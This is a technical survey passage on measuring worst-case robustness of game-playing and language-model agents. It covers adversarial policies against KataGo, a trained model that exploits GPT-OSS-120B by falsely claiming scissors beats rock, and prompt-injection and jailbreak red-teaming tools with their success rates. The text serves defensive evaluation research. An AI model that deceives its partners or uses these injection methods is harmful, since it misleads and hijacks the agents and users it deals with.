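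A failed search gives no upper bound. The agent may be strong, or the search may have been too short, badly tuned or restricted to the wrong moves. An upper bound requires a calculation that covers every strategy open to the opponent, such as an exact best response.

This limits what an evaluator can discard. If the opponents found by search win 0.3 per game against policy P and 0.1 against policy Q, Q may still be more exploitable than P. But if an exact calculation shows that Q's exploitability is at most 0.2, an evaluator who cares only about the worst case can discard P without knowing exactly how exploitable it is.

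### Poker programs that did worse than folding

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em can have more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore used a quick approximation called local best response. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of cards the program being tested might hold, and updates these by Bayes' rule after each of the program's actions. It then chooses its own action assuming that nobody will bet again.

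Suppose it has nothing to call and is considering a bet of size b. If the program folds with probability f, and local best response otherwise wins with probability w, the bet is worth

f·pot + (1 − f)·[w·(pot + b) − (1 − w)·b].

With a pot of 10, a bet of 10, f = 0.6 and w = 0.3, this comes to 5.6. If the chance of winning without a bet is 40%, checking is worth 4, so the method bets. Looking one action ahead is crude, but every action is legal, so the winnings are a valid lower bound on what the worst opponent could win.

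In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, every match between the top three programs was decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested local best response against the second- and third-placed programs and some older ones, and it won several big blinds per hand. A program that folds every hand loses only 0.75, so every competition program they tested was more exploitable than that. Much of the weakness came from treating groups of similar hands as identical. The leading programs all did this, which may be why their matches against each other exposed so little of the weakness.

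The method can also miss a great deal. Lisý and Bowling tried it on a program that always calls, whose exploitability they could work out by hand:

| Opponent | Winnings in big blinds per hand |
|---|---|
| Local best response, fold or call only | 0 |
| Local best response, betting in all four rounds | 34 |
| Local best response, betting only in the last two rounds | 49 |
| Exact best response | about 50 |

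The first search finds nothing because neither player ever bets. The second search bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, even though later cards may still lower that chance. Forcing it to wait makes it almost perfect.

Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with tree search and a neural network that learns to exploit the frozen agent. In a simplified version of the same game, their method found 69% of the always-call program's exploitability, while local best response found 99%. For a program that plays at random, their method found 99% and local best response found 65%. An evaluator can run both methods and keep the larger figure, because both figures are lower bounds on the agent's exploitability.

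They also tested the method on Leduc poker, where the exact worst-case loss is known. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning lost 0.72 per game to a program close to equilibrium, but about 2.2 to the learned best response. Testing the agent only against the near-equilibrium program would have shown a third of the loss that the search found.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a more encouraging trend in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Opponents trained against an early version of the agent won about 1.0 units per round, while those trained against later versions won about 0.25. The agent probably became less exploitable, but its weaknesses may only have become harder to find.

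### Exact exploitability and the policy-gradient study

Exact calculation is now practical for some fairly large games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) presents software for five of them: Liar's Dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states, meaning situations that a player can tell apart. Earlier papers mostly reported exact results for Leduc poker, which has 936.

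The software describes a policy by the probability it gives to each sequence of the player's own moves. With the agent frozen, each of the opponent's sequences contributes a fixed amount to the expected score. The software can then find the best response by working backwards from the end of the game and choosing the best move at each information state. This takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds and covers every legal opponent, so the result is both an upper and a lower bound.

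Rudolph and colleagues used it to test the common belief that policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information. These general-purpose methods adjust a neural network in small steps towards actions that have scored well. Because of this belief, many researchers developed specialised algorithms from game theory instead. Rudolph and colleagues compared three policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD) with four specialised ones: NFSP, based on fictitious play; PSRO, based on double oracle; ESCHER, designed to minimise regret at each information state; and R-NaD, a less standard policy-gradient method.

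For each of the 35 combinations of game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, for 5,250 runs. They then retrained the best five settings for each combination with ten new seeds, so that lucky tuning runs would not inflate the final results. This added 1,750 runs, and all 7,000 together took more than 345,000 processor-hours.

The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO found equilibria in one version of Hex with some seeds but was mostly uncompetitive elsewhere. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games.

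Rudolph and colleagues then played the algorithms' selected policies against each other. This could have produced a different ranking, because the policy with the better worst case can lose to a particular rival. The policy-gradient methods beat or matched all the others, in agreement with the worst-case results.

They were still exploitable. In one version of Hex, MMD's exploitability was about 0.20 when measured with a learned opponent, on a scale where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. A solver that stores a separate strategy for every information state reached an exploitability of about 0.001 in the same game.

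The old belief may be partly due to one setting, the entropy coefficient, which controls how much a policy is rewarded for staying random. The best values in the study were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. An evaluator who trains an attacker with default settings could make the same mistake. In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), Samuel Sokota, one of the researchers, says the field had not done the engineering needed to evaluate these algorithms rigorously.

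Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one algorithm from each game-theoretic family, and all the algorithms still seemed to be improving when training stopped at 10 million steps.

The paper also describes an unusual case in which a strategy's score against a random opponent is enough to prove that it never loses. In Hex with hidden moves, one fixed strategy for the first player has an expected score of exactly 1 against an opponent that moves at random. The random opponent plays every legal sequence of moves with nonzero probability, so a single losing line would pull the average below 1. Therefore, no opponent can beat the strategy. The proof works only if the score is perfect and calculated exactly, so winning every game in a large sample would not be enough.

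### Adversarial policies in Go

Go is far too large for exact calculation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for an opponent that could beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. KataGo's training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor (GPU).

The adversary began with a random network and learned from games against a frozen KataGo. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the network's weights. A beginner learns little from losing every game to a superhuman program, so training started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones. Training then increased the number of "visits", a measure of how much KataGo searches before each move.

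The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after only 20.4 GPU-days of training. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The adversary lost all 1,000 test games against a version of KataGo that could not make such passes.

They then repeated the search against the repaired program. Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired program playing without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the original program at 4,096 visits, a setting well beyond human strength, and 72%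 of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

Both adversaries lose to amateurs. A tournament limited to strong players would have excluded them, and an average score would have hidden their success against KataGo. If the second adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo and none against 19 other entrants, its average would be below 5%. It is still indispensable for testing KataGo, even though it plays too badly to be a useful candidate itself.

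Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Strong players had little reason to try moves that would lose to a competent human. Self-play didn't find the trap either, perhaps because an opponent with the same blind spot neither sets it nor punishes a player who falls into it. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

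In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained the trap. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each:

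| Defended program | Adversary's method | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gives KataGo a chance to sacrifice two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
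| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these adversaries found variants of the ring that a human player would handle as easily as the original. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the 2022 adversary, which had never trained against it.

The defences made attacks take more computation and worked well against any fixed adversary. But the nine-round experiment shows how misleading a failed search can be. The last adversary in the series won 42% of games against the same program that, with one-sixteenth as many visits (4,096), had cut the separately trained adversary's win rate to 4%. The 4% result alone would have made the program look almost safe. Similarly, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions they had trained against, but the ninth later beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier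 searches had got stuck.

They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, which requires searches that use less computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing and trains no opponent. It searches directly for situations that an agent handles badly and keeps a varied collection of them instead of only the worst.

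### Searches against language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied the frozen-agent method to a negotiation game. In each round, two players receive private rock-paper-scissors hands. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. Both earn most over time if they report their hands honestly and give the coins to whoever values them more.

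The researchers trained a small 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended similarly.

The same search failed against agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that teaches an agent to favour its partner when their recent dealings have gone well and to retaliate when they have not. On average across the eight runs, the would-be exploiter learned to cooperate because cooperation brought it a higher reward.

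This result is weaker than it may appear. The search looked for opponents that earn the most for themselves, and because the game is not zero-sum, these need not be the ones that hurt the agent most. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 with each other but 26.2 against greedy opponents, which earned only 30.0 themselves. An opponent that gives up some of its own earnings can therefore lower the agent's score by about 15 points, and a search for profitable opponents is not designed to find it. Piche and colleagues do not claim a worst-case guarantee.

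Which attack is worst also depends on the defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) measured how often four adaptive attacks made language models comply with harmful requests. GCG, which optimises a string of characters to add to the request, was the most successful against the original Qwen model, at 61.6%. After safety training with Self-RedTeam, GCG was the least successful, at 23.4%, while an attacker model trained by the researchers reached 40.9%. As in NIST's hijacking tests, testing the new model only with the attack that worked best on the old one would understate the risk.

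Language models can also run the search. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated car and a humanoid robot over eight generations. New attacks defeated earlier defences, and in generations five and six the attackers began to target the new defence. For the humanoid, the researchers also ran each attack with the defence switched off and excluded those that did no harm even then, because a feeble attack would otherwise count as a success for the defence. Each robot had only one eight-generation run, so the order of events might differ in another run.

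### Whether the worst opponent will appear

A worst-case opponent may never appear in practice. For three years or more, KataGo's users apparently met nobody who knew the ring trap, and a program that gave up playing strength to avoid it would have served them less well. In the running example, an agent that meets X in 90% of encounters averages 3.6 with A and 2.5 with D. Choosing D to guard against an opponent who always plays Y would lower that average by 1.1, possibly with no benefit.

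The usual reply is that a motivated opponent chooses its strategy after seeing the agent. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for agent-hijacking attacks, likewise argues that the attacker moves last and adapts to deployed defences. How often an attack appeared in the past is then a poor guide to how often it will appear, because it was rare only while nobody knew that it worked. Wang and colleagues used thousands of GPU-days to find the ring trap, but after they published it, other people needed almost no computation to copy it and beat several leading Go programs.

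The two positions differ on how many opponents will react to the agent, and in the running example that share determines whether A or D is better. Suppose a share s of opponents study the agent and play its worst case, while the rest still play X 90% of the time. A then averages 3.6·(1 − s) and D still averages 2.5, so A is better if s is below about 31%. If a successful attack makes A lose 100 points instead of scoring 0, the threshold falls to about 1%.

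The objection is therefore strongest when opponents cannot study the agent or make repeated attempts, gain little from its failure, and can do only limited damage, as with a game program for casual players. The reply holds when attackers can query the agent or a close copy of it, reuse an attack that works, and profit from a single success, as they can with an assistant that handles passwords or payments.

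For cases in between, the effort the search takes is useful evidence. Timbers and colleagues note that a chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, though only the first takes any effort to beat. Tseng and colleagues count the computing needed to train a winning adversary as one measure of robustness. This is only an estimate of what an attacker would need, since a better search method or a published attack can quickly reduce the amount.

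## Red-team experiments: attack success and technique coverage

Red-team experiments usually try many types of attack on the same agent. In a payoff table, each type of attack is a column and each model or defence under test is a row. The cells can hold survival rates, meaning the share of test scenarios in which the attacker fails. (The attack success rate is 100% minus the survival rate.) Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two models:

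| Model | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Q | 85% | 80% | 70% |

If the evaluator tests only types 1 and 2, P's lowest survival rate is 85% and Q's is 80%, so P looks safer. Adding type 3 reverses the ranking, because P's lowest rate drops to 50% and Q's only to 70%.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, state the general rule. If R(c) is a model's survival rate against the best attacker who uses only type c, then

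lowest R(c) among the tested types ≥ lowest R(c) among all types.

Adding a type can lower the minimum survival rate but never raise it, so a test that omits types overstates the worst-case rate unless it includes the type the model is weakest against. Omitting types can raise or lower the average. P's average survival rises from 77% to 90% without type 3 and falls to 67.5% without type 1.

Even the lowest survival rate in a row can be too optimistic, because an attacker may try several types of attack on the same scenario. If each rate in the table comes from the same 100 scenarios, the three types break 5, 15 and 50 of P's scenarios. An attacker who tries all three breaks between 50 and 70, depending on how much these groups overlap, so P's survival rate is between 30% and 50%. Finding the exact rate requires the results for each scenario.

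### Letting the attacker choose

A test of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash suggests that an evaluator can't avoid the problem just by letting an adaptive attacker, one that revises its attacks after seeing how the agent responds, use any type of attack. According to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model survived an adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios at 150 attempts, but in only 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker had to keep to a single technique.

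The unrestricted attacker could also have used that technique, so a perfect search would have reduced survival to 36% or less. The 60% figure was therefore at least 24 points too high. The search had not made full use of an available column, although nobody had removed one from the test.

The attacker's skill also affects the result. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used a group of AI agents that work in parallel and share notes to search for attacks. They tested this method on 100 scenarios of prompt injection, the kind of attack behind agent hijacking. Less than 1% of attacks reused from a public competition between human red teamers succeed against recent Gemini models. But every model they tested became markedly less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable.

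### More successes, fewer vulnerabilities

An attacker can achieve a high success rate by repeating one attack that works. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts the distinct vulnerabilities its automated red-teaming system finds. A vulnerability is a combination of a harmful consequence, an attack method and a place where the malicious text can enter, such as a calendar. It counts as found if at least one test of that combination succeeds.

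The system has two components, which the paper calls experts. One explores combinations with little or no evidence so far, and the other repeats, repairs and extends promising tests. A run has eight rounds, and each expert can propose up to eight tests per round. He and colleagues also ran each expert alone:

| Search | Share of tests that succeed | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
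| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only search had a higher success rate than the other single-expert search but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. It found fewer partly because it could only develop candidates from a survey of the agent made before any tests ran.

The choice of attacking model can have a similar effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Luna on both of the study's benchmarks, but its successes were concentrated on fewer kinds of harm. On a scale from 0 (all successes cause one kind of harm) to 1 (successes are spread evenly over all kinds), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.59 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.87.

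Defences can also rank differently by attack success rate than by number of vulnerabilities. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, banking and other tools, He and colleagues tested three published defences. PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, Spotlighting to 45.9%, and MELON only to 51.0%. But MELON reduced the number of distinct vulnerabilities the most. Damianakis and Psounis give the reductions as 18.8% for MELON, 12.5% for PI-Guard and 7.3% for Spotlighting.

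The disagreement arises because a success rate is an average over a mixture of attacks, and here the red-teaming system's search sets the weights. A vulnerability that the search revisits 20 times counts 20 times in the success rate but only once in the list. Estimating what real attackers will do requires evidence from the field, which neither weighting provides.

### AutoPI's comparison of attackers

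AutoPI is an automated attacker designed to find many ways of breaking a model. It works through PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how their text is constructed. The version in the study has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. AutoPI's full sweep tries a fixed template, then one attack for each sub-technique, then up to three revisions of each failed attack, for at most 529 attempts per scenario. Technique coverage is the share of the 34 techniques that appear in at least one successful attack.

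In the main experiment, Damianakis and Psounis attacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on 949 AgentDojo scenarios, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. They compared AutoPI with AgentDojo's own template and three adaptive attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, Climbing the Hill trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo uses a language model to improve attacks without prior training.

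AutoPI uses about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt and PIMiner about 14, so the comparison of success rates matches attackers by total compute rather than by number of attempts. Each attacker gets as much compute as AutoPI's full sweep, and any training counts toward that limit. This allows about 32 attempts per scenario by PIMiner and 41 by Climbing the Hill.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered |
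|---|---|---|
| Benchmark template, one attempt | 10.4% | 5 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, revising the template only | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

AutoDojo, which covered 21 techniques, is missing from the table because it skips AgentDojo's largest task suite. The full sweep covered 91% of the techniques, and no rival covered more than 65%, but the sweep broke only about half as many scenarios as Climbing the Hill. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes shared one technique.

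The coverage figures come from a separate test in which each attacker ran for as long as time and computing allowed. The other three attackers all had more attempts than their equal share, so a shortage of computing does not explain why they covered fewer techniques than AutoPI. An attacker with more successes also has more chances to cover a technique. In samples of 98 successes each, AutoPI's full sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner in these samples is much smaller than in the table.

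A more serious worry is that the measurement is circular, because AutoPI generates its attacks from the same taxonomy used to measure their variety. To reduce this risk, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful text in three separate calls, without telling it which attacker wrote the text or which technique the text was supposed to use. They also measured variety without the taxonomy, by how far apart the texts lie in a language model's numerical representation. Across all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI's full sweep on one such measure and beat it on another. AutoPI led on both measures when the comparison left out scenarios that the benchmark's template could already break.

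Results against a stronger target, Claude Haiku 5.5, are harder to interpret because so few attacks succeeded that one more or one fewer could change the figures considerably. Of 97 scenarios, AutoPI's full sweep succeeded in six, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each succeeded in five. The paper describes AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than the other methods', but the 20% is a difference of one scenario. AutoPI's successes covered five of the six classes, compared with four for Climbing the Hill, two for PIMiner and one for AutoDojo.

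### Weaknesses of coverage as a criterion

Coverage depends heavily on how finely the taxonomy divides attacks. The same set of AutoPI successes covers 100% of the classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques. Splitting a technique in two can lower the percentage without any change in the agent or the attacks. The denominator excludes attack types that nobody has thought of, and estimating how many of these remain requires different methods.

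A technique also counts as fully covered after one success, so a technique that breaks 1 of 949 scenarios contributes as much to coverage as one that breaks 500, although the second is far more dangerous if attackers can choose. Reporting each technique's success rate next to the coverage figure would solve this problem if the attacker tried every technique on every scenario. But AutoPI stops at its first success in each scenario, so techniques late in its sweep have fewer chances to succeed.

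Unlike a random mix of two attacks, an attack that uses both techniques in one text is a new column and needs its own test, because it may work where each technique fails alone. In the PIAtlas research, the median human-curated template combined three techniques, whereas AutoPI aims for a single sub-technique per attack. Including every pair would add 8,646 candidates per scenario, and every group of three another 374,660.

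Taxonomies with several dimensions have the same problem. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for personal assistants that keep files and memories between tasks. It classifies each test by nine kinds of risk, twelve strategies, two stages of attack and five places where malicious text can persist, which makes 1,080 combinations. The generator counts the tests in each combination and favours combinations with few. The benchmark has 330 cases, so even if it includes every category on every dimension, more than two thirds of the combinations have no test.

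Coverage depends on both the attacker and the target. Low coverage may mean that a model resists most techniques, or that the attacker hardly tried them. Qwen3.6-35B appeared vulnerable to between 20 and 31 techniques, depending on which adaptive attacker tested it.

### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, in the way that a survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for a wider population of patients. Defining this probability requires four things:

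- a criterion for what counts as a success;
- a distribution of goals that attackers may pursue;
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information;
- a rule for combining individual attempts into one rate.

Two rates can be compared if they meet two conditions: conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are meaningful to compare. A trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this condition, however many patients it had. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own probability, so the test prompts must represent the intended goals and the judge of success must apply the intended criterion.

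The rule for combining attempts can greatly change the reported success rate. An attack that works in 2% of independent attempts has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 150 attempts, so both "2%" and "95%" could describe the same attack on the same model. The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to convert one figure to the other, because the result also depends on how success varies across scenarios. Suppose two models each have an average attack success rate of 10% per attempt. Attacks on the first have a 10% chance of success at every attempt in every scenario, while attacks on the second always succeed in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. After 20 attempts per scenario, the attacker has succeeded at least once in about 88% of scenarios against the first model but only 10% against the second.

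Chouldechova and colleagues found such differences in spread in practice. They tested a model on 100 harmful prompts while varying its temperature, a setting that controls how random its replies are. The average success rate of single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success rates across prompts changed greatly.

By this standard, several of the figures above are not comparable. ASPIRE's 52.4% is a share of individual tests, while AutoPI's 42.9% is a share of scenarios broken within 529 attempts. He and colleagues also compare ASPIRE with rival attackers that reached at most 0.7%, but the rivals were limited to fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE could write its own user requests and choose its own harmful consequences. The comparison shows that a wider search finds weaknesses that the benchmark's tasks do not reveal, but not that ASPIRE outperforms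 the rivals on the same task.

Two tests of the same model can also appear to contradict each other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a 0.0% attack success rate against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on two prompt-injection tests, one of them adapted from AgentDojo. Kurakin and colleagues found that the same model had remarkably low resistance. Their attackers adapted to the target and pursued harmless goals, such as making the agent call an irrelevant tool. The goals were harmless because a model deceived by an injection may still refuse to do something obviously dangerous. Both results can be right because the tests measure different probabilities.

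AutoPI's comparison on AgentDojo comes closer to meeting the conditions because its attackers share the same scenarios, target and success criterion. Their preparation differs, though, because PIMiner built its library on AgentDojo against the same Qwen model. The ranking also depends on the budget. On the first attempt, PIMiner breaks 31.9% of scenarios and AutoPI 10.4%, but with equal compute, AutoPI's template-revising version leads PIMiner 68.2% to 57.3%. An evaluator should compare attackers at the same number of attempts if each failure might alert a defender, and at the same amount of compute if attackers can retry unnoticed.

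Attacks also vary in the length of the exchange. Conley and Chang (2026) report in *Proprietary Problems* that testing models with both single prompts and longer conversations ranked them differently than either method alone.

### Failures of the attacker

A failed attack may reflect the attacker's limitations instead of the target's strength. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) separated the two by setting up a server with three deliberately vulnerable services and attacking it. Four language models each made 100 independent attempts with the same instructions and control software. The target was vulnerable in every run, so no failure could mean that it was secure.

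| Attacking model | Runs that exploited all services | Distinct strategies in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 69 |

Gemini was more reliable than GPT-4o-mini but used about half as many strategies, so a defender who studied only Gemini's attacks would see a narrower range of behaviour. Even qwen, the least reliable model, used more strategies than Gemini. A defender who ran GPT-4o-mini only once, however, would have a 44% chance of seeing no complete attack. The strategy counts include unsuccessful runs, unlike technique coverage, which measures the variety of successes.

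Claude's figures are not comparable with the other models'. Erdem meant to run all four models at a temperature of 0.3, but Claude ran at 1.0, and service outages cut 39 of its runs short. An earlier draft counted the outages as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 42%. This was a failure of measurement validity, which more runs would not have corrected. All four models are also well behind current ones, so the study is more useful for its method than for its success rates.

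Qwen failed in 52 other runs because it declared the job finished before it had exploited every service, and GPT-4o-mini failed in 23 because it ran out of its 25 permitted steps. Erdem cites a survey which found that earlier studies typically ran each model one to ten times. At qwen's success rate, a single run would fail 75% of the time, and ten runs would all fail about 6% of the time.

### Dropping an attack type that failed

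In principle, a type of attack that never works is the easiest column to remove. If its true success rate is at most epsilon against every model under comparison, dropping it changes each model's worst-case survival by at most epsilon. The same limit applies when an attacker can try every type, because the dropped type could have broken at most that share of additional scenarios. But for such an attacker, the limits add up when several types are dropped, so twenty types that might each break 0.7% of scenarios could together break 14%.

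The evaluator must estimate epsilon from a finite number of failed attacks. If an attack fails in all of n independent scenarios, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3% for 97 scenarios and 0.3% for 949. Judging all 34 PIAtlas techniques at once requires a higher limit of about 6.5/n, or 0.7% for 949 scenarios. However, AgentDojo's 949 scenarios reuse the same 97 user tasks, so they are not fully independent and the true limits are higher.

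These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that its own zeros do not imply a zero failure rate against other attacks or environments. The choice of attacker also affects which techniques succeed. Three techniques never succeeded in AutoPI's full sweep against Qwen3.6-35B but did succeed for a rival attacker, and between them the attackers made all 34 techniques work at least once. An evaluator who dropped every technique that failed would have lost three working techniques if AutoPI were the only attacker, and twelve if PIMiner were.

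The evaluator should also check why the attacks failed. In AutoPI's test on another benchmark, IPI Arena, the model that writes the attacks produced nothing usable in 24% of the sweep's attempts because it declined some of the goals, so those attempts didn't test the target. He and colleagues record the point at which each attack stalled and do not treat failure as proof of security. If the agent never opened the document that contained the malicious text, for example, the test doesn't show how it would have responded. Some attacks fail because the agent can't do the attacker's task, which an evaluator can check by giving it the same task as a direct user request.

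Evaluators can therefore drop an attack type from routine tests of an unchanged agent if several capable attackers have tried it, their attempts reached the agent, and the upper bound on its success rate is low enough given the harm one success could do. If one success could empty a bank account, even a bound of 0.3% may be too high.

Changing the model can make any of this evidence out of date. A more capable model may be able to complete an attacker's task that its predecessor could not, and safety training can strengthen one defence while weakening another. Damianakis and Psounis cite two examples. Anthropic found that training Claude to recognise malicious instructions in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted in. In another study, adding a narrow set of attacks to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family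 of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The software around a model can also affect attack success. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), the success rates for GPT-5.1 in one category of attack were 100% and 89% in OpenAI's agent software, but 33% and 78% in OpenClaw. In another category, both rates were 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 100% for GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw. Many of the paper's rates are multiples of a half or a third, which suggests only a few cases per category, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

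The KataGo experiments showed that replaying old attacks is not enough to test a new defence. Damianakis and Psounis replayed successful AutoPI attacks, unchanged, against three defences, and between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. They describe these rates as lower bounds because AutoPI had no chance to adapt.

Evaluators should therefore save the attacks they drop, rerun a sample of them after each change to the model or its defences, and let an adaptive attacker develop new attacks of the same types. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar practice at Google DeepMind, where a suite of adaptive attacks runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

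## Inference: attacks not yet found and attackers seen in the field

An attack that failed in every red-team test may still work occasionally, and there may be effective attacks that nobody tried. Statistical methods can bound both risks, but only if future attacks resemble those in the sample. Competitions and incident records give some evidence on whether they do.

### Attacks that have never succeeded

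Suppose an attack has probability p of succeeding at each attempt. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So an evaluator who has seen n failures and no successes can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which the previous section used to limit the success rates of attack types that had failed.

After 1,000 failures the limit is 0.3%, so a million attempts could still include as many as 3,000 successes. Showing that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds would take about three million failures in a row. One success among the n attempts raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

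The attempts must also be independent. If an evaluator sends 50 prompts 20 times each, and the wording decides almost every outcome, the 1,000 attempts carry little more information than 50 would. The limit is then closer to 6% than to 0.3%.

### Attack types that have never appeared

The Good-Turing method estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next attack will be of a type not yet seen. The estimate is the share of sampled attacks whose type occurs exactly once in the sample.

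We can see why this works by removing each attack from the sample in turn and checking whether its type appears among the rest. The type will be missing only if it occurs once in the whole sample. The share of attacks whose type is missing is the share that would have been new to a sample one attack smaller.

If 40 of 1,000 sampled attacks are of types seen once, the estimate is 4%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same idea to factual errors and quote a bound on the estimator's accuracy. With N independent samples, the error exceeds the following amount with a probability of at most γ:

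1/N + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/N).

With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the error is about 16 percentage points, so the missing mass could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Reducing the error to 2 points takes roughly 64,000 samples, because dividing the error by 8 requires 64 times as much data.

The typical error is much smaller than this guarantee suggests. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that the largest possible mean squared error for any distribution is about 0.608/N. With 1,000 samples, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points. If 15 types in the example occur exactly twice, the paper's formula gives an error of about 0.8 points. So 4% is a reasonable best estimate, but an evaluator who needs a guarantee must allow for the wider range.

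The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If an evaluator sorts 1,000 attacks into the six classes of PIAtlas, the taxonomy behind AutoPI, probably no class will occur exactly once, so the estimate will be zero. Sorting by exact wording would make nearly every attack a separate type and bring the estimate close to 100%.

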